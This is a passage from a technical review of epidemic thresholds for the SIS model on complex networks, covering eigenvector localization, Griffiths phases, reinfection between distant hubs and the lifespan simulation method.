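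The localized range also depends on network size. At γ = 4, a network with one-eighth as many nodes has a largest hub about half as big, which would usually be below the required 214. Its principal eigenvector would then be delocalized, and the range would disappear.

### Real networks and heavy links

Goltsev and colleagues made the same comparison for several real networks. The first three in the table link physicists who wrote papers together.

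| Network | Nodes | Largest degree | Degree needed | Inverse participation ratio | Same, with link weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter | 40,421 | 278 | 2,604 | 0.008 | 0.34 |
| High-energy theory | 8,361 | 50 | 521 | 0.042 | 0.35 |
| Astrophysics | 16,706 | 360 | 5,415 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 19 | 53 | 0.041 | – |
| Internet routers | 192,244 | 1,071 | 11,947 | 0.010 | – |
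| Karate club | 34 | 17 | 37 | 0.073 | – |

None of the hubs is large enough relative to its surroundings to localize the eigenvector, and Goltsev and colleagues classed all the unweighted networks as delocalized. Two of the networks became localized when their links were weighted. A link's weight represents how often two people are in contact, and it multiplies the transmission rate. One link in the condensed-matter network had a weight of 34.3, compared with an average of 0.51, and one in the high-energy network had a weight of 34, compared with an average of 0.97. Two nodes joined by such a link can keep reinfecting each other even if neither has an unusual number of contacts.

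The heavy pair is only part of the explanation. For the condensed-matter network, Goltsev and colleagues' formula for two linked hubs predicts an eigenvalue of 34.5 and a participation ratio of 0.49. The computed values were 47.6 and 0.34, the latter close to the 0.33 that an even spread over three nodes would give. Other strong links nearby probably contribute.

The label "delocalized" is also doubtful for some of these networks. The unweighted high-energy network has an eigenvalue of 23 and a participation ratio of 0.0417. A group of 24 people who have all written papers with one another would give exactly these two numbers. The weighted astrophysics network, also classed as delocalized, has an α₁ of 0.0018, which is almost the same as in the simulated network with the localized eigenvector and far from the value of order 1 that a delocalized eigenvector should give.

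### Localization on a star or on the densest core

Goltsev and colleagues had considered localization only on a fixed number of nodes. In *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015) also called an eigenvector localized if a finite share of its squared weight sits on a growing set of nodes, as long as that set makes up a vanishing fraction of the network. Under this definition, an eigenvector is delocalized only if its participation ratio falls as 1/N.

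On uncorrelated networks with γ above 5/2, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano confirmed the earlier result that the participation ratio settles at a constant and the eigenvector's weight is concentrated on the largest hub and its neighbors. Below 5/2, they found that the ratio falls with N, but much more slowly than the 1/N expected from full delocalization, which Goltsev and colleagues had predicted.

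The reason is that the entries in this range are proportional to degree, as in heterogeneous mean-field theory. The participation ratio is then ⟨k⁴⟩/(N⟨k²⟩²), and with the usual cap on degrees it falls as

N^(−(3−γ)/2).

At γ = 2.1 the exponent is 0.45, so in a network a thousand times larger the ratio is only about 22 times smaller.

In this case, the eigenvector's weight is concentrated on the densest core. A K-core is the set of nodes left after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than K remaining contacts, and the densest core is the nonempty K-core with the highest K. Its size grows as N^((3−γ)/2), so its share of the network shrinks toward zero as N increases, yet it holds more than half of the eigenvector's squared weight.

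Liu and Van Mieghem describe a simple network with this kind of localization. It has m hubs, all linked to one another, and each hub has m leaves. Λ₁ is m, and nearly all the squared weight is on the hubs. With m = 100, the network has 10,100 nodes, and about 20 of them are infected when the effective infection rate is 10 per cent above 1/Λ₁. The number of hubs and the number of infected nodes both grow as √N.

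The star and the core also explain the two cases in the formula for Λ₁. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2017) approximates the largest eigenvalue as the larger of √k_max, which comes from the hub's star, and the average degree within the densest core. In uncorrelated networks that average is close to ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and substituting this value gives the older formula. Across 109 real networks, the average error was 121 per cent for the older formula and 28 per cent for the new one.

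The degree exponent alone does not determine the type of localization. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also studied networks that grow by preferential attachment, where each new node is more likely to link to existing nodes that already have many links. Removing the least connected nodes undoes the growth step by step, so these networks have no core denser than the whole. The eigenvector is concentrated on the hub and its neighbours for every γ, even below 5/2, and it remained so after they reshuffled the links.

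### Whether localization refutes the threshold

A vanishing α₁ is not enough to show that the eigenvalue threshold is wrong. α₁ also vanishes when the eigenvector is localized on the core. If the eigenvector's entries are proportional to degree, α₁ equals ⟨k⟩⟨k²⟩/⟨k³⟩, which falls roughly as N^(−1/2) for γ below 5/2. Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral properties and the accuracy of mean-field approaches for epidemics*, simulated SIS on networks with γ = 2.3 and up to 100 million nodes. The measured threshold approached 1/Λ₁ as the networks grew, although the original argument implies that 1/Λ₁ should be misleading in this case.

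One reason is that α₁ describes only a narrow range of λ just above a given network's threshold. If λ stays fixed while N grows, λΛ₁ rises well above 1 and many other eigenvectors become active. Liu and Van Mieghem noted that the number of large hubs in a power-law network grows without limit, so infection can persist at nodes where the principal eigenvector has almost no weight. At λ = 0.1, for example, a star needs more than 100 leaves to sustain infection in mean-field theory. With γ = 4 and a smallest degree of 3, a few dozen nodes in a million have that many contacts, and their share of the network does not shrink as N grows. Mean-field theory therefore predicts a small but finite infected fraction. A separate objection is that the theory ignores the possibility of infection dying out by chance around each hub.

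Silva and colleagues gave another reason. The correlations between neighbours that mean-field theory leaves out may let infection spread from the localized set to the rest of the network, so a state that is localized in the theory could be a full epidemic in the actual process.

Localization is still a sign that the predicted threshold may be inaccurate. At γ = 3.5, where the eigenvector is concentrated on a star, Silva and colleagues found that 1/Λ₁ and the measured threshold both fell towards zero as N grew, but 1/Λ₁ fell further below the measured threshold in relative terms. Both quenched mean-field theory and its pair version were more accurate when the eigenvector was not strongly localized or the gap between the two largest eigenvalues was large.

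### A survey of 38 real networks

In *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading* (2018), Pastor-Satorras and Castellano chose 38 real networks in which the largest hub lies outside the densest core, so that they could distinguish localization on the core from localization on the star around the hub. They measured how much of the eigenvector's squared weight was on each. By their figures, the core alone held more than half the weight in 15 networks and the star alone in 11. In one small network, the characters of *Les Misérables*, the core and star overlapped and each held more than half.

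The remaining 11 do not fit this division. In eight of them, each set held less than an eighth of the weight. Some of these eigenvectors were still localized, but on other groups of nodes, as in the US patent citation network and the Pennsylvania road network.

The clearest cases were DBpedia and a network of high-energy physicists. In DBpedia, which has 3.9 million nodes, the star of a single hub held 98 per cent of the weight. In the physicists' network, which has 5,835 nodes, a core of 19 people, all linked to one another, held 99.7 per cent. A densest core can thus be much smaller than a hub's star. Whether the weight is on a star or a core matters for immunization, because removing the largest hub lowered Λ₁ by 21 per cent in DBpedia but had no visible effect in the physicists' network.

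Comparing √k_max with the core's average degree often correctly identified whether the star or the core held most of the eigenvector's weight, but not always. In one network of condensed-matter physicists, the core had the higher value (29 against 16.7), yet the star held 69 per cent of the weight. In the CiteSeer citation network, the star had the higher value, but the core held 66 per cent. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found the comparison unreliable when both values were similarly far from the true Λ₁. However, it also failed in an Amazon network from 2003, where Λ₁ was 23.6, much closer to the star's 20.5 than to the core's 6.6, but the star held less than 1 per cent of the weight.

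### Directed networks

If links carry infection in only one direction, a hub loses most of its advantage, because the nodes it infects usually cannot infect it back. Müller and Metz analysed large random directed networks with quenched mean-field theory. They assumed that the number of links into a node is unrelated to the number of links out of it, so nodes that are easy to infect are on average no better at infecting others. The epidemic threshold is then λ = 1/c, where c is the mean number of outgoing links. It does not otherwise depend on the degree distribution, so even a power law with very large hubs does not reduce it to zero.

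This simple result holds only if infection rates do not vary too much between links. If the rates have mean λ and standard deviation σ, there is a gap between the first two eigenvalues only if c is greater than 1 + σ²/λ². With λ = 0.5, the threshold is at c = 2, and the gap exists there if σ is below 0.5.

For larger σ, the largest eigenvalue no longer gives the threshold, even within mean-field theory. At σ = 0.6, the eigenvalue criterion puts the threshold at c ≈ 1.64, but Müller and Metz found no epidemic below c = 2, because in the limit of large N the eigenvector has almost no weight on nearly all nodes. This supports the idea that a localized eigenvector can make the eigenvalue criterion fail, though the cause here is uneven infection rates, not hubs. The shape of the distribution of rates also matters in this range. A large enough σ ended the epidemic when many rates were close to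 zero, but not when all rates were above a minimum.

The analysis builds on Metz and Neri (2020), *Localization and universality of eigenvectors in directed random graphs*, which gives exact formulas for the participation ratio in infinitely large networks. Metz and Neri multiplied the usual ratio by N, so that it stays finite for a delocalized eigenvector and diverges for a localized one. They found two causes of divergence for the principal eigenvector. The first is large variation in the link weights, which are the infection rates in an epidemic. If r is the rate on a link, localization occurs when c³ < ⟨r⁴⟩/⟨r⟩⁴. With equal rates the right-hand side is 1, so this kind of localization does not occur when c is above 1. The second cause is a degree distribution with an infinite fourth moment, which for a power law means γ ≤ 5.

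Müller and Metz found the same divergence in the infection probabilities close to the threshold. In their example with λ = 0.5, the divergence should in theory begin at σ of about 0.36. But between 0.36 and 0.5, another measure of unevenness, ⟨ρ²⟩/⟨ρ⟩², stays finite. This is possible only if a finite share of nodes has infection probabilities comparable to the average, so the infection is not confined to a vanishing fraction of the network, even though a few nodes have much higher probabilities than the rest. Müller and Metz left open how the number of infected nodes grows with N.

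### Checking a single network

For an undirected network, these results suggest the following check.

1. Compute Λ₁ and the principal eigenvector by starting with 1 on every node and repeatedly multiplying by the adjacency matrix. A localized eigenvector needs more repetitions. Compute the next few eigenvalues and eigenvectors as well.
2. Calculate the participation ratio Σfᵢ⁴ and the sum Σfᵢ/Σfᵢ³, which equals Nα₁. One-tenth of this sum is the predicted number of infected nodes at 10 per cent above 1/Λ₁.
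3. Rank the nodes by fᵢ² and take the smallest set that holds 75 per cent of the total, as Pastor-Satorras and Castellano did. Compare this set with the largest hub's star and with the densest core.
4. If the set is small, find the first eigenvector that is spread widely. One over its eigenvalue is a rough estimate of the λ at which infection spreads beyond the local centres.

The 75 per cent limit is arbitrary, and so is any dividing line between small and large participation ratios. Localization describes how the ratio changes as N grows, but a real network can usually be observed at only one size. A ratio of 0.04 could come from a group of 25 nodes that would stay the same size in a larger network, or from a core that would grow with the network. If Λ₁ and Λ₂ are nearly equal, the first eigenvector alone is also a poor predictor of where infection will settle.

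A network of a million nodes can be too small to show where the eigenvector localizes as networks grow. In simulated networks with γ = 2.8, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found little of the eigenvector's weight on the largest hub below a million nodes, although theory predicts that for this exponent it eventually localizes on that hub and its neighbours. The hub's weight exceeded that of the rest of the core only above 10 million nodes.

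## The view that infection around hubs decays slowly and does not persist

Localization concerns how much of the network is infected in the steady state of quenched mean-field theory, but Lee and colleagues disputed that such a steady state exists at small λ. In mean-field theory, a hub with k contacts stays active forever once λ exceeds 1/√k. In the SIS model, the hub and its infected contacts will eventually all recover by chance, and activity there ends unless infection arrives from elsewhere. On this view, hubs at small λ can delay the end of an infection for a very long time but cannot prevent it.

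### How long a star stays infected

If λ is small, about λk of a star's k leaves are infected at any time while the hub is infected. When the hub recovers, each infected leaf either recovers before transmitting, with probability 1/(1 + λ), or reinfects the hub. The infection ends if every leaf recovers first, which has probability

(1/(1 + λ))^(λk) ≈ exp(−λ²k).

The hub therefore recovers about exp(λ²k) times before the infection dies out. Each cycle of recovery and reinfection takes roughly one mean recovery time, so the lifetime of the infection is also of order exp(λ²k). One factor of λ in the exponent comes from the number of infected leaves, and the other from each leaf's chance of reinfecting the hub. Huang and Durrett (2019), in *The Contact Process on Periodic Trees*, proved that this exponent is correct to leading order when λ is small and λ²k is large.

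For stars of ordinary size the formula gives lifetimes that are too long, because the hub often recovers before the number of infected leaves has built up to λk. Cai, Wu and Holme (2021), in *Multistage onset of epidemics in heterogeneous networks*, allowed for this. They estimated that the number of infected leaves when the hub recovers is, on average,

m = (λ²k − 1)/(λ(1 + λ)),

and that the lifetime is

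T = (1 + τ)e^(λm)/(1 + λm),

where τ is the mean time until a leaf reinfects the hub. In simulations of a star with 300 leaves, this was more accurate than earlier formulas. For a star with 400 leaves, the two estimates give the following orders of magnitude, in mean recovery times.

| λ | exp(λ²k) | Lifetime by the formula of Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9 million | 20,000 |
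| 0.3 | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^10 |

All three values of λ are above the star's mean-field threshold of 0.05. At λ = 0.1, mean-field theory predicts a permanent state with about 27 infected leaves, but the infection lasts about six recovery times. At λ = 0.3, the infection lasts about 50 million years if recovery takes a day.

In a network, the hub's contacts have other contacts, which might prolong the infection. Huang and Durrett proved that several further layers of nodes do not raise the exponent above λ²k to leading order if these nodes have far fewer contacts than the hub and λ is of order √(ln k/k). *Metastable Localization of Diseases in Complex Networks* (2016) examined a hub with 100 contacts in a large network where every other node had 6. Infection around this hub should become permanent at a λ of about 0.10, according to the tree formula of Goltsev and colleagues. In the simulations,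 its average lifetime stayed finite above that value, up to the surrounding network's threshold of 0.2026.

### Many hubs that die out one by one

A large network has many hubs, and infection lasts far longer around some than around others. Physicists had already seen something similar in disordered materials, where a few unusual regions can stay in a different state from the rest for a very long time. Phases with such regions are called Griffiths phases, after Robert Griffiths, who described a related effect in magnets in 1969.

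Muñoz, Juhász and colleagues (2010), in *Griffiths phases on complex networks*, applied the idea to epidemics. If regions of size s able to sustain infection occur with probability proportional to e^(−cs), and each stays active for a time of order e^(bs), then only regions larger than (ln t)/b are still active at time t. Their share is of order e^(−c(ln t)/b) = t^(−c/b). The infected fraction therefore falls as a power of time, although the infection in each region ends at an exponential rate. The exponent c/b depends on λ because b does.

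Lee and colleagues took the hubs of a power-law network as the rare regions. If the hubs act independently, those still active at time t have a degree above roughly

K = (ln t)/λ².

Each has about λk infected contacts. Adding these up over all degrees above K gives an infected fraction proportional to

λ^(2γ−3) (ln t)^(−(γ−2)).

This decay is even slower than a power of t, because large hubs are less rare than the large regions in the previous example. When γ = 4, ln t doubles between 10^4 and 10^8 recovery times, so a hub needs twice the degree to still be active. Such hubs are one-eighth as common, but each has twice as many infected contacts, so the infected fraction falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

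Lee and colleagues used a different lifetime, exp(aλk) with a constant a, which they derived from the time it takes for all nodes around a hub to be healthy at the same moment. For small λ this is far too long, because it ignores the leaves' dependence on a single hub. Both formulas give the same power of ln t, since both exponents are proportional to k. The assumption that hubs act independently matters more, because if one hub can restart the infection around another, the lifetime of an isolated star no longer limits how long the infection lasts.

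### Degree-ordered percolation

Lee and colleagues expected the infection to become permanent once the active areas around the hubs joined up. To test whether this can happen at arbitrarily small λ, they proposed degree-ordered percolation, which uses only the contact network. The method is to mark nodes one by one, from highest degree to lowest, and record the fraction marked when a connected cluster of marked nodes first contains a finite fraction of the network. If the marked fraction tends to zero as the network grows, the hubs are in direct contact and the epidemic threshold should be zero. If it stays positive, the threshold should be finite.

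In a random graph, the nodes of degree K and above form such a cluster if the sum of k(k − 1)P(k) over these degrees exceeds ⟨k⟩. For γ below 3, the sum grows without limit as the network grows, so the condition holds however large K is. For γ above 3, it holds only if K is small enough. At γ = 4 with a smallest degree of 3, K must be about 13 or less, and nodes of degree 13 or more make up just under 1 per cent of the network. In computations on random graphs of 10,000 to 10 million nodes, Lee and colleagues found a positive fraction except when γ was small. They concluded that the SIS threshold is probably finite on these graphs, but called this evidence indirect.

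The test is indirect because it treats two hubs as separate even if they share a neighbour that could pass the infection between them. This was Boguñá and colleagues' main objection. The test also cannot locate the threshold. Even in mean-field theory, a node with 13 contacts needs a λ of about 0.28 to sustain infection, whereas at γ = 4 ordinary transmission between nodes should already spread the infection widely at a λ of about 0.2.

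### Two networks with the same degrees

Lee and colleagues also simulated SIS on an artificial network, the (3,3)-flower. It starts as a single link, and each step replaces every link with two paths of three links each. Each step doubles the degree of every existing node, so the degrees follow a power law with γ ≈ 3.58. It also triples the distances between existing nodes, so the hubs move ever farther apart.

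They estimated a threshold of about 0.65 in the limit of infinite size. At λ = 0.56, on a network of about 1.3 million nodes, the infected fraction fell in steps. This agrees well with infection dying out independently around each hub. All degrees in the flower are powers of 2, so hubs of the same degree should lose their infection at about the same time. The infected fraction should then stay roughly level until infection dies out around hubs of the next higher degree.

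The (1,5)-flower replaces each link with a direct link and a path of five links. It has the same degree exponent, but linked hubs stay linked. The simulations on this network were consistent with a threshold of zero. The degree distribution alone therefore cannot determine whether the threshold vanishes.

However, the two networks also differ in their distances, so the comparison does not show that direct contact between hubs is the deciding factor. Distances in the (1,5)-flower grow only as ln N, as in a random graph. In the (3,3)-flower, as Boguñá and colleagues pointed out, they grow as N^0.61, faster than the largest degree, which grows as N^0.39. Infection around a hub then dies out before it can reach another hub, even with many intermediate nodes to pass it on. A random graph with γ above 3 has few direct links between its hubs, like the (3,3)-flower, but short distances, like the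 (1,5)-flower, so neither simulation shows what happens there.

### Slow decay on random power-law networks

Direct simulations on random graphs at first seemed to support Lee and colleagues. In *Griffiths effects of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on random power-law networks*, Cota, Ferreira and Ódor (2015) simulated infections on up to 500 networks with γ = 3.5 and 10 million nodes each. The infected fraction, averaged over all networks, fell as (ln t)^(−1.5), exactly the predicted power.

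On some individual networks, the infection died out quickly. On others, which had larger hubs, the infected fraction settled at a nearly constant level for a long time. The slow decay appeared only in the average over these networks. It therefore came from independent hubs in separate networks, whereas Lee and colleagues expected it from independent hubs within one network.

Cota and colleagues found stronger evidence against a lasting Griffiths phase by testing networks of increasing size. They capped the degrees so that the largest hub varied less. At λ = 0.088, the average infected fraction behaved as follows.

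| Nodes | Infected fraction over time |
|---|---|
| 1 million | exponential decay |
| 10 million | decay as a power of time |
| 100 million | constant level after an initial fall |

The slow decay did not continue on the largest networks, whereas in a lasting Griffiths phase it should have. The estimated threshold fell from about 0.12 at a million nodes to 0.075 at 100 million, dropping below the fixed value of λ. Cota and colleagues concluded that the slow decay is a finite-size effect.

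They located the slow range between two values of λ. The largest hub became active at the lower value, which fell as about N^(−0.2). The infection spread through the network at the upper value, which fell as about N^(−0.09). At that rate, halving the upper value takes about 2,000 times as many nodes. If these trends continue, both values tend to zero, but the ratio of the upper to the lower keeps growing. Slow decay around hubs can therefore be relevant in any real network, even if it disappears as N goes to infinity.

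Cota and colleagues also thought that the hubs were already reinfecting one another in this range. When they immunized everything except the largest hub and its contacts, the infected fraction rose roughly as λ^2.0, compared with λ^2.8 on the full network. This comparison is less convincing, because more hubs become active as λ rises, which would steepen the increase on the full network even if every hub acted alone.

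### Several susceptibility peaks

Ferreira and colleagues had found two susceptibility peaks on large networks with γ = 3.5. In *Multiple phase transitions of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model on complex networks* (2014), simulations of single networks produced three or more. The additional peaks appeared only if there were large gaps between the degrees of the biggest hubs. At each peak, the infection quickly extended to a larger part of the network.

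Cai and colleagues explained the peaks by the activation of one hub after another. They placed a hub with 1,000 leaves and a hub with 300 leaves at various distances. When the hubs were in direct contact, there was one peak, because the larger hub kept the smaller one active from the start. When they were farther apart, there were two. The first peak came where the larger hub could sustain infection, at

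λ = (1 + √(1 + 8k))/(2k),

or about 0.045. The second came where the larger hub could reinfect the smaller one about once during each of the smaller hub's active periods. By their formula, this happens at a λ of about 0.16 if the hubs are two links apart and about 0.20 if they are four links apart. Two more links reduce the rate at which infection gets through by a factor of λ², but the lifetime of the smaller star rises so steeply with λ that a small increase makes up for it.

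The same sequence appeared in a random network with γ = 4.5, 10 million nodes and a largest degree of 314. The formula predicts the first peak at about λ = 0.08. At λ = 0.22, only about two hubs seemed to be active nearly all the time, and the infection spread through the whole network at around λ = 0.25. Over most of this range, the infection was confined to a few hubs, as Lee and colleagues had described. But the results for the two stars show that hubs can reinfect each other without direct contact, which contradicts the assumption behind Lee and colleagues' finite threshold.

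### Where Griffiths phases are robust

Muñoz and colleagues had already conjectured that random graphs do not have Griffiths phases caused by their structure alone. They used the topological dimension D, where the number of nodes within distance l of a given node grows as l^D. On a lattice or a ring, D is finite, and even a large region can be far from most of the network. On a small-world network, the number of nodes grows exponentially with distance, so D is infinite. Any region of moderate size then borders much of the network and can hardly remain isolated.

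They simulated the physicists' contact process rather than SIS. On a ring with a few long-range links and a dimension of about 1.2, they found power-law decay for λ between 2.65 and 2.81. These values are high because the contact process divides λ among a node's neighbours. When long-range links were common enough to make the dimension infinite, the slow decay disappeared. *Rare region effects in the contact process on networks* (Juhász, Ódor and colleagues, 2011) also reports Griffiths phases in networks of this kind with finite dimension, even when the infection rate is the same everywhere. The (3,3)-flower fits the pattern, since its dimension is about 1.6.

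An infinite dimension does not rule out a Griffiths phase if something else separates the regions. Muñoz and colleagues found one on an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 3 after they made more than two-thirds of the nodes unable to transmit, which left the others in small, disconnected clusters. Modules, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the outside, can have a similar effect. In *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks*, Moretti and Muñoz (2013) found Griffiths phases in models of the brain built from modules nested within larger modules.

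Cota, Ódor and Ferreira (2018), in *Griffiths phases in infinite-dimensional, non-hierarchical modular networks*, showed that slow decay does not require nested modules. They simulated SIS on up to 30,000 modules of 1,000 nodes each, with only five links leaving each module. The network as a whole was a small world. For λ between 0.089 and 0.12, the infected fraction fell as a power of time, and the decay hardly changed when they increased the number of modules thirtyfold. This time the power-law decay appeared in single networks, so it did not come from averaging over different ones.

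The Griffiths phase also required the modules to differ from one another. It disappeared when every node had degree 4 and the same recovery rate, but returned when half the nodes recovered at a rate of 0.1 and the other half at 1.9. Variation in module size had the opposite effect. When sizes followed a power law with exponent 4, the range of slow decay was narrower, and with exponent 2.5 it disappeared, because a single module could then contain a large part of the network.

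Cota and colleagues capped the degrees at 58 in the networks with unequal degrees to keep the threshold finite. In the version with equal modules, the cap also means that no module can stay active beyond some fixed, very long time, so the power-law decay must eventually give way to a faster one. The version with a size exponent of 4 avoids this limit because its largest modules grow with the network.

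## The view that distant hubs reinfect one another

Lee and colleagues' argument for a finite threshold assumes that hubs can reinfect one another only through direct contact. Boguñá and colleagues calculated how fast infection travels between distant hubs along chains of ordinary nodes, and whether it arrives in time to keep the hubs infected. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, had already used reinfection along such chains in a proof.

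Earlier threshold calculations had included reinfection, but only between neighbours. Parshani, Carmi and Havlin (2009), in *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks*, calculated the probability π that a node reinfects the neighbour it caught the infection from. This is lower than the probability p of infecting any other neighbour, because the first node has to recover before it can catch the infection again, and another of its contacts may reinfect it first. Let κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 be the average number of further contacts of a node reached along a link (the quantity B in the tree formula of Goltsev and colleagues). The threshold condition is then

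pκ + π = 1.

Mean-field theory in effect sets π equal to p, and in the SIR model π is zero. The SIS threshold therefore lies between the mean-field and SIR thresholds. On an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 4, the critical p is 0.2 in mean-field theory and 0.25 for SIR, and Parshani and colleagues obtained about 0.226 for SIS with long infections. Their formula gives a positive threshold for γ above 3, because it depends on the degrees only through κ, which is finite in that range. The formula leaves out the long-lasting activity around a large hub.

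### A model on a longer time scale

Boguñá and colleagues described SIS on a time scale so long that a hub's brief recoveries do not matter. In this coarse-grained model, a node counts as susceptible only when it and all its contacts are susceptible. Any node can infect any other, however far apart they are:

dρᵢ/dt = −δᵢρᵢ + (1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ λᵢⱼρⱼ.

The equation has the same form as quenched mean-field theory, but with different rates. The recovery rate of a node with k contacts is

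δ = exp(−a(λ)k),

the inverse of the star's lifetime, where a(λ) is roughly proportional to λ² when λ is small. The infection rate between two nodes at distance d is

λ·exp(−b(λ)(d − 1)), with b(λ) = ln(1 + 1/λ).

The second formula comes from a chain of nodes whose first node is always infected. Each later node, once infected, has probability λ/(1 + λ) of infecting the next before it recovers, so on average it must be infected 1 + 1/λ times to transmit once. Each extra link multiplies the travel time by this factor, which is 11 at λ = 0.1. Over five links, the infection gets through about once in 146,000 recovery times.

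In random graphs with short distances, the average distance between nodes of degree k and k′ is

d = 1 + ln(N⟨k⟩/(kk′))/ln κ.

Putting this into the infection rate gives λ(kk′/(N⟨k⟩))^(b/ln κ), so nodes with more contacts exchange infection faster. Boguñá and colleagues tested this prediction on a network with γ = 3.5 by keeping one node permanently infected and recording when the infection first reached the others. These times depended on degree as predicted.

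### Hub lifetime and travel time

Whether two hubs can keep each other infected depends on which grows faster with N, the lifetime of the infection around a hub or its travel time between hubs. The table compares the two at λ = 0.1 for γ = 4 and a smallest degree of 3. The lifetimes come from an approximate formula in the 2013 paper, 2·exp(λ²k/4), and both quantities are in units of the mean recovery time.

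| Nodes | Largest degree | Distance between two such hubs | Travel time | Lifetime around one hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 3.4 | 3,400 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 3,000 | 4.9 | 105,000 | 3,600 |
| 1 trillion | 30,000 | 6.3 | 3.2 million | 7 × 10^32 |

The travel time grows roughly as the square root of N, because distances grow only as ln N. The lifetime grows exponentially with the largest degree, which grows as the cube root of N. In a large enough network, the infection around one hub therefore lasts long enough to reach another hub many times over. The formula underestimates the lifetime around very large hubs. With Huang and Durrett's exponent of λ²k, the lifetime already exceeds the travel time in the network of a billion nodes.

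For the threshold, Boguñá and colleagues added up the contributions of all nodes. A small amount of infection grows in the coarse-grained model if

λN Σₖ P(k) τ(k, λ) (k²/(N⟨k⟩))^(b/ln κ) > 1,

where τ = 1/δ is the lifetime around a node of degree k. This resembles the condition that R₀ exceed 1, with the infection of a hub's whole neighbourhood counted as one case. Each term is the number of nodes of a given degree, times how long each stays active, times the rate at which it infects another node of the same degree.

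For large N, the largest hubs dominate the sum. Its logarithm then contains one positive term, a(λ)k_max, and negative terms that grow only as ln N. If the degree distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential, k_max grows faster than ln N, so the positive term eventually outgrows the negative ones at any fixed λ, however small. Boguñá and colleagues concluded that the threshold tends to zero on all small-world random graphs with such a distribution, including power laws with any γ. In their calculation, the threshold falls as 1/√k_max, apart from logarithmic corrections. Quenched mean-field theory gives nearly the same rate, but they claimed that a finite fraction of all nodes is infected above their threshold.

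### Why the result is an upper bound

Infection travels less easily in the coarse-grained model than in the real network. The model allows only one path between two hubs and gives the nodes along it no other contacts. In a real network there are many paths, and the nodes on them have other neighbours that can reinfect them. If infection persists in the model, it should also persist in the real network, so the true threshold should be no higher than the model's.

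This is a physical argument, not a proof. The coarse-grained equation treats the states of different hubs as independent and replaces actual distances with averages. It also leaves out ordinary spread from neighbour to neighbour. That spread gives another upper limit on the threshold, for which Boguñá and colleagues used the mean-field SIR threshold, ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), because a newly infected node usually has one neighbour already infected, the one that infected it. In an infinite network with γ = 3.5 and a smallest degree of 3, this limit is about 0.15, compared with 0.13 for heterogeneous mean-field theory.

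The conclusion is narrower than the one Castellano and Pastor-Satorras drew in 2010, that the threshold vanishes whenever the largest degree grows without limit. The new argument does not apply to Erdős–Rényi graphs, where the largest degree grows more slowly than ln N. In simulations of such graphs with an average degree of 5, Boguñá and colleagues found that the threshold quickly approached 1/5.

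Networks with long distances, such as the (3,3)-flower, are another exception. If distances grow as N^β, the time an infection takes to travel between hubs grows exponentially with N^β, so hubs stay infected long enough to reinfect one another only if the largest degree grows faster than N^β. Boguñá and colleagues wrote that the threshold vanishes only if this condition holds. But their argument gives an upper bound on the threshold, and the true threshold could vanish even if that bound does not. The evidence for a nonzero threshold on the flower is therefore still Lee and colleagues' simulations.

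### The lifespan method

Boguñá and colleagues considered quasi-stationary simulations unreliable for γ above 3, where the susceptibility can have several peaks. They instead introduced the lifespan method, which follows single outbreaks.

1. Infect only the node with the most contacts.
2. Run the simulation until the infection dies out or half of all nodes have been infected at least once. Count a run that reaches half as endemic and stop it there.
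3. Average the duration of the runs that died out, and repeat for different values of λ. The λ at which this average peaks is the estimated threshold.

Well below the threshold, all runs die out quickly. Closer to it, they last longer. Above it, a run that survives for long usually reaches half the network and is left out of the average, so the remaining runs are short. Starting at the largest hub reduces the noise, and according to Boguñá and colleagues, the starting node does not affect where the average duration peaks. Changing the 50 per cent limit also made no qualitative difference.

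Mata, Boguñá and colleagues (2014), in *Lifespan method as a tool to study criticality in absorbing-state phase transitions*, tested the method on the physicists' contact process on a one-dimensional lattice, where the threshold is known precisely. The results agreed with the known value and with quasi-stationary simulations. But the process has only one transition on a lattice, so the test does not show which transition the method finds when a network has several.

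On power-law networks, the estimated threshold fell steadily with network size, both for γ = 3.5 with a smallest degree of 3 (up to 100 million nodes) and for γ = 4 with a smallest degree of 2 (up to 10 million). It was close to the upper bound calculated from star lifetimes measured in simulations, even at γ = 4, where hubs have little direct contact. The estimate was above the heterogeneous mean-field threshold in small networks, but it was always below the SIR value.

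Boguñá and colleagues also ran the method on isolated stars with the same largest degree as the networks, at γ = 3.5. The infection's lifetime peaked at a lower λ on the stars than on the full networks. At the star's peak, the infection in the full network reached only the hub and its neighbours, and the share of nodes ever infected shrank as N grew. At the network's peak, this share stayed finite. The network's peak therefore marks a transition beyond the activation of its largest star. The share includes every node infected at least once, so it does not measure the fraction infected at any one time.

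### The comment by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues accepted the coarse-grained equation for the sake of argument and asked how many nodes it predicts will stay infected. As in quenched mean-field theory, growth from a very low level does not guarantee that a finite fraction of the network stays infected.

For γ above 3, they added up the infection reaching one node from all the others and found that the total rate is at most of order

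λN^(−(γ−3)b/((γ−1)ln κ)).

A node stays active only if this rate exceeds its recovery rate, exp(−a(λ)k). The logarithm of the reinfection time grows as ln N, and the logarithm of the lifetime grows as k, so only nodes with a degree above some multiple of ln N remain active. Counting about λk infected contacts around each, the infected fraction is at most of order

(ln N)^(−(γ−2)),

which tends to zero. The decline is very slow. At γ = 4, going from a million nodes to a trillion doubles ln N and reduces the bound to a quarter. Allowing for many paths between hubs does not change the argument, because at small λ the infection rate still falls exponentially with distance.

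Lee and colleagues also doubted that the fraction of nodes ever infected was the right measure and called for simulations of the fraction infected at a given time.

### The reply

Boguñá conceded the first point for the coarse-grained equation, in which only nodes with degrees above order ln N stay active. But the equation treats the nodes between hubs only as a route for the infection, whereas in the real network they also become infected and should be counted.

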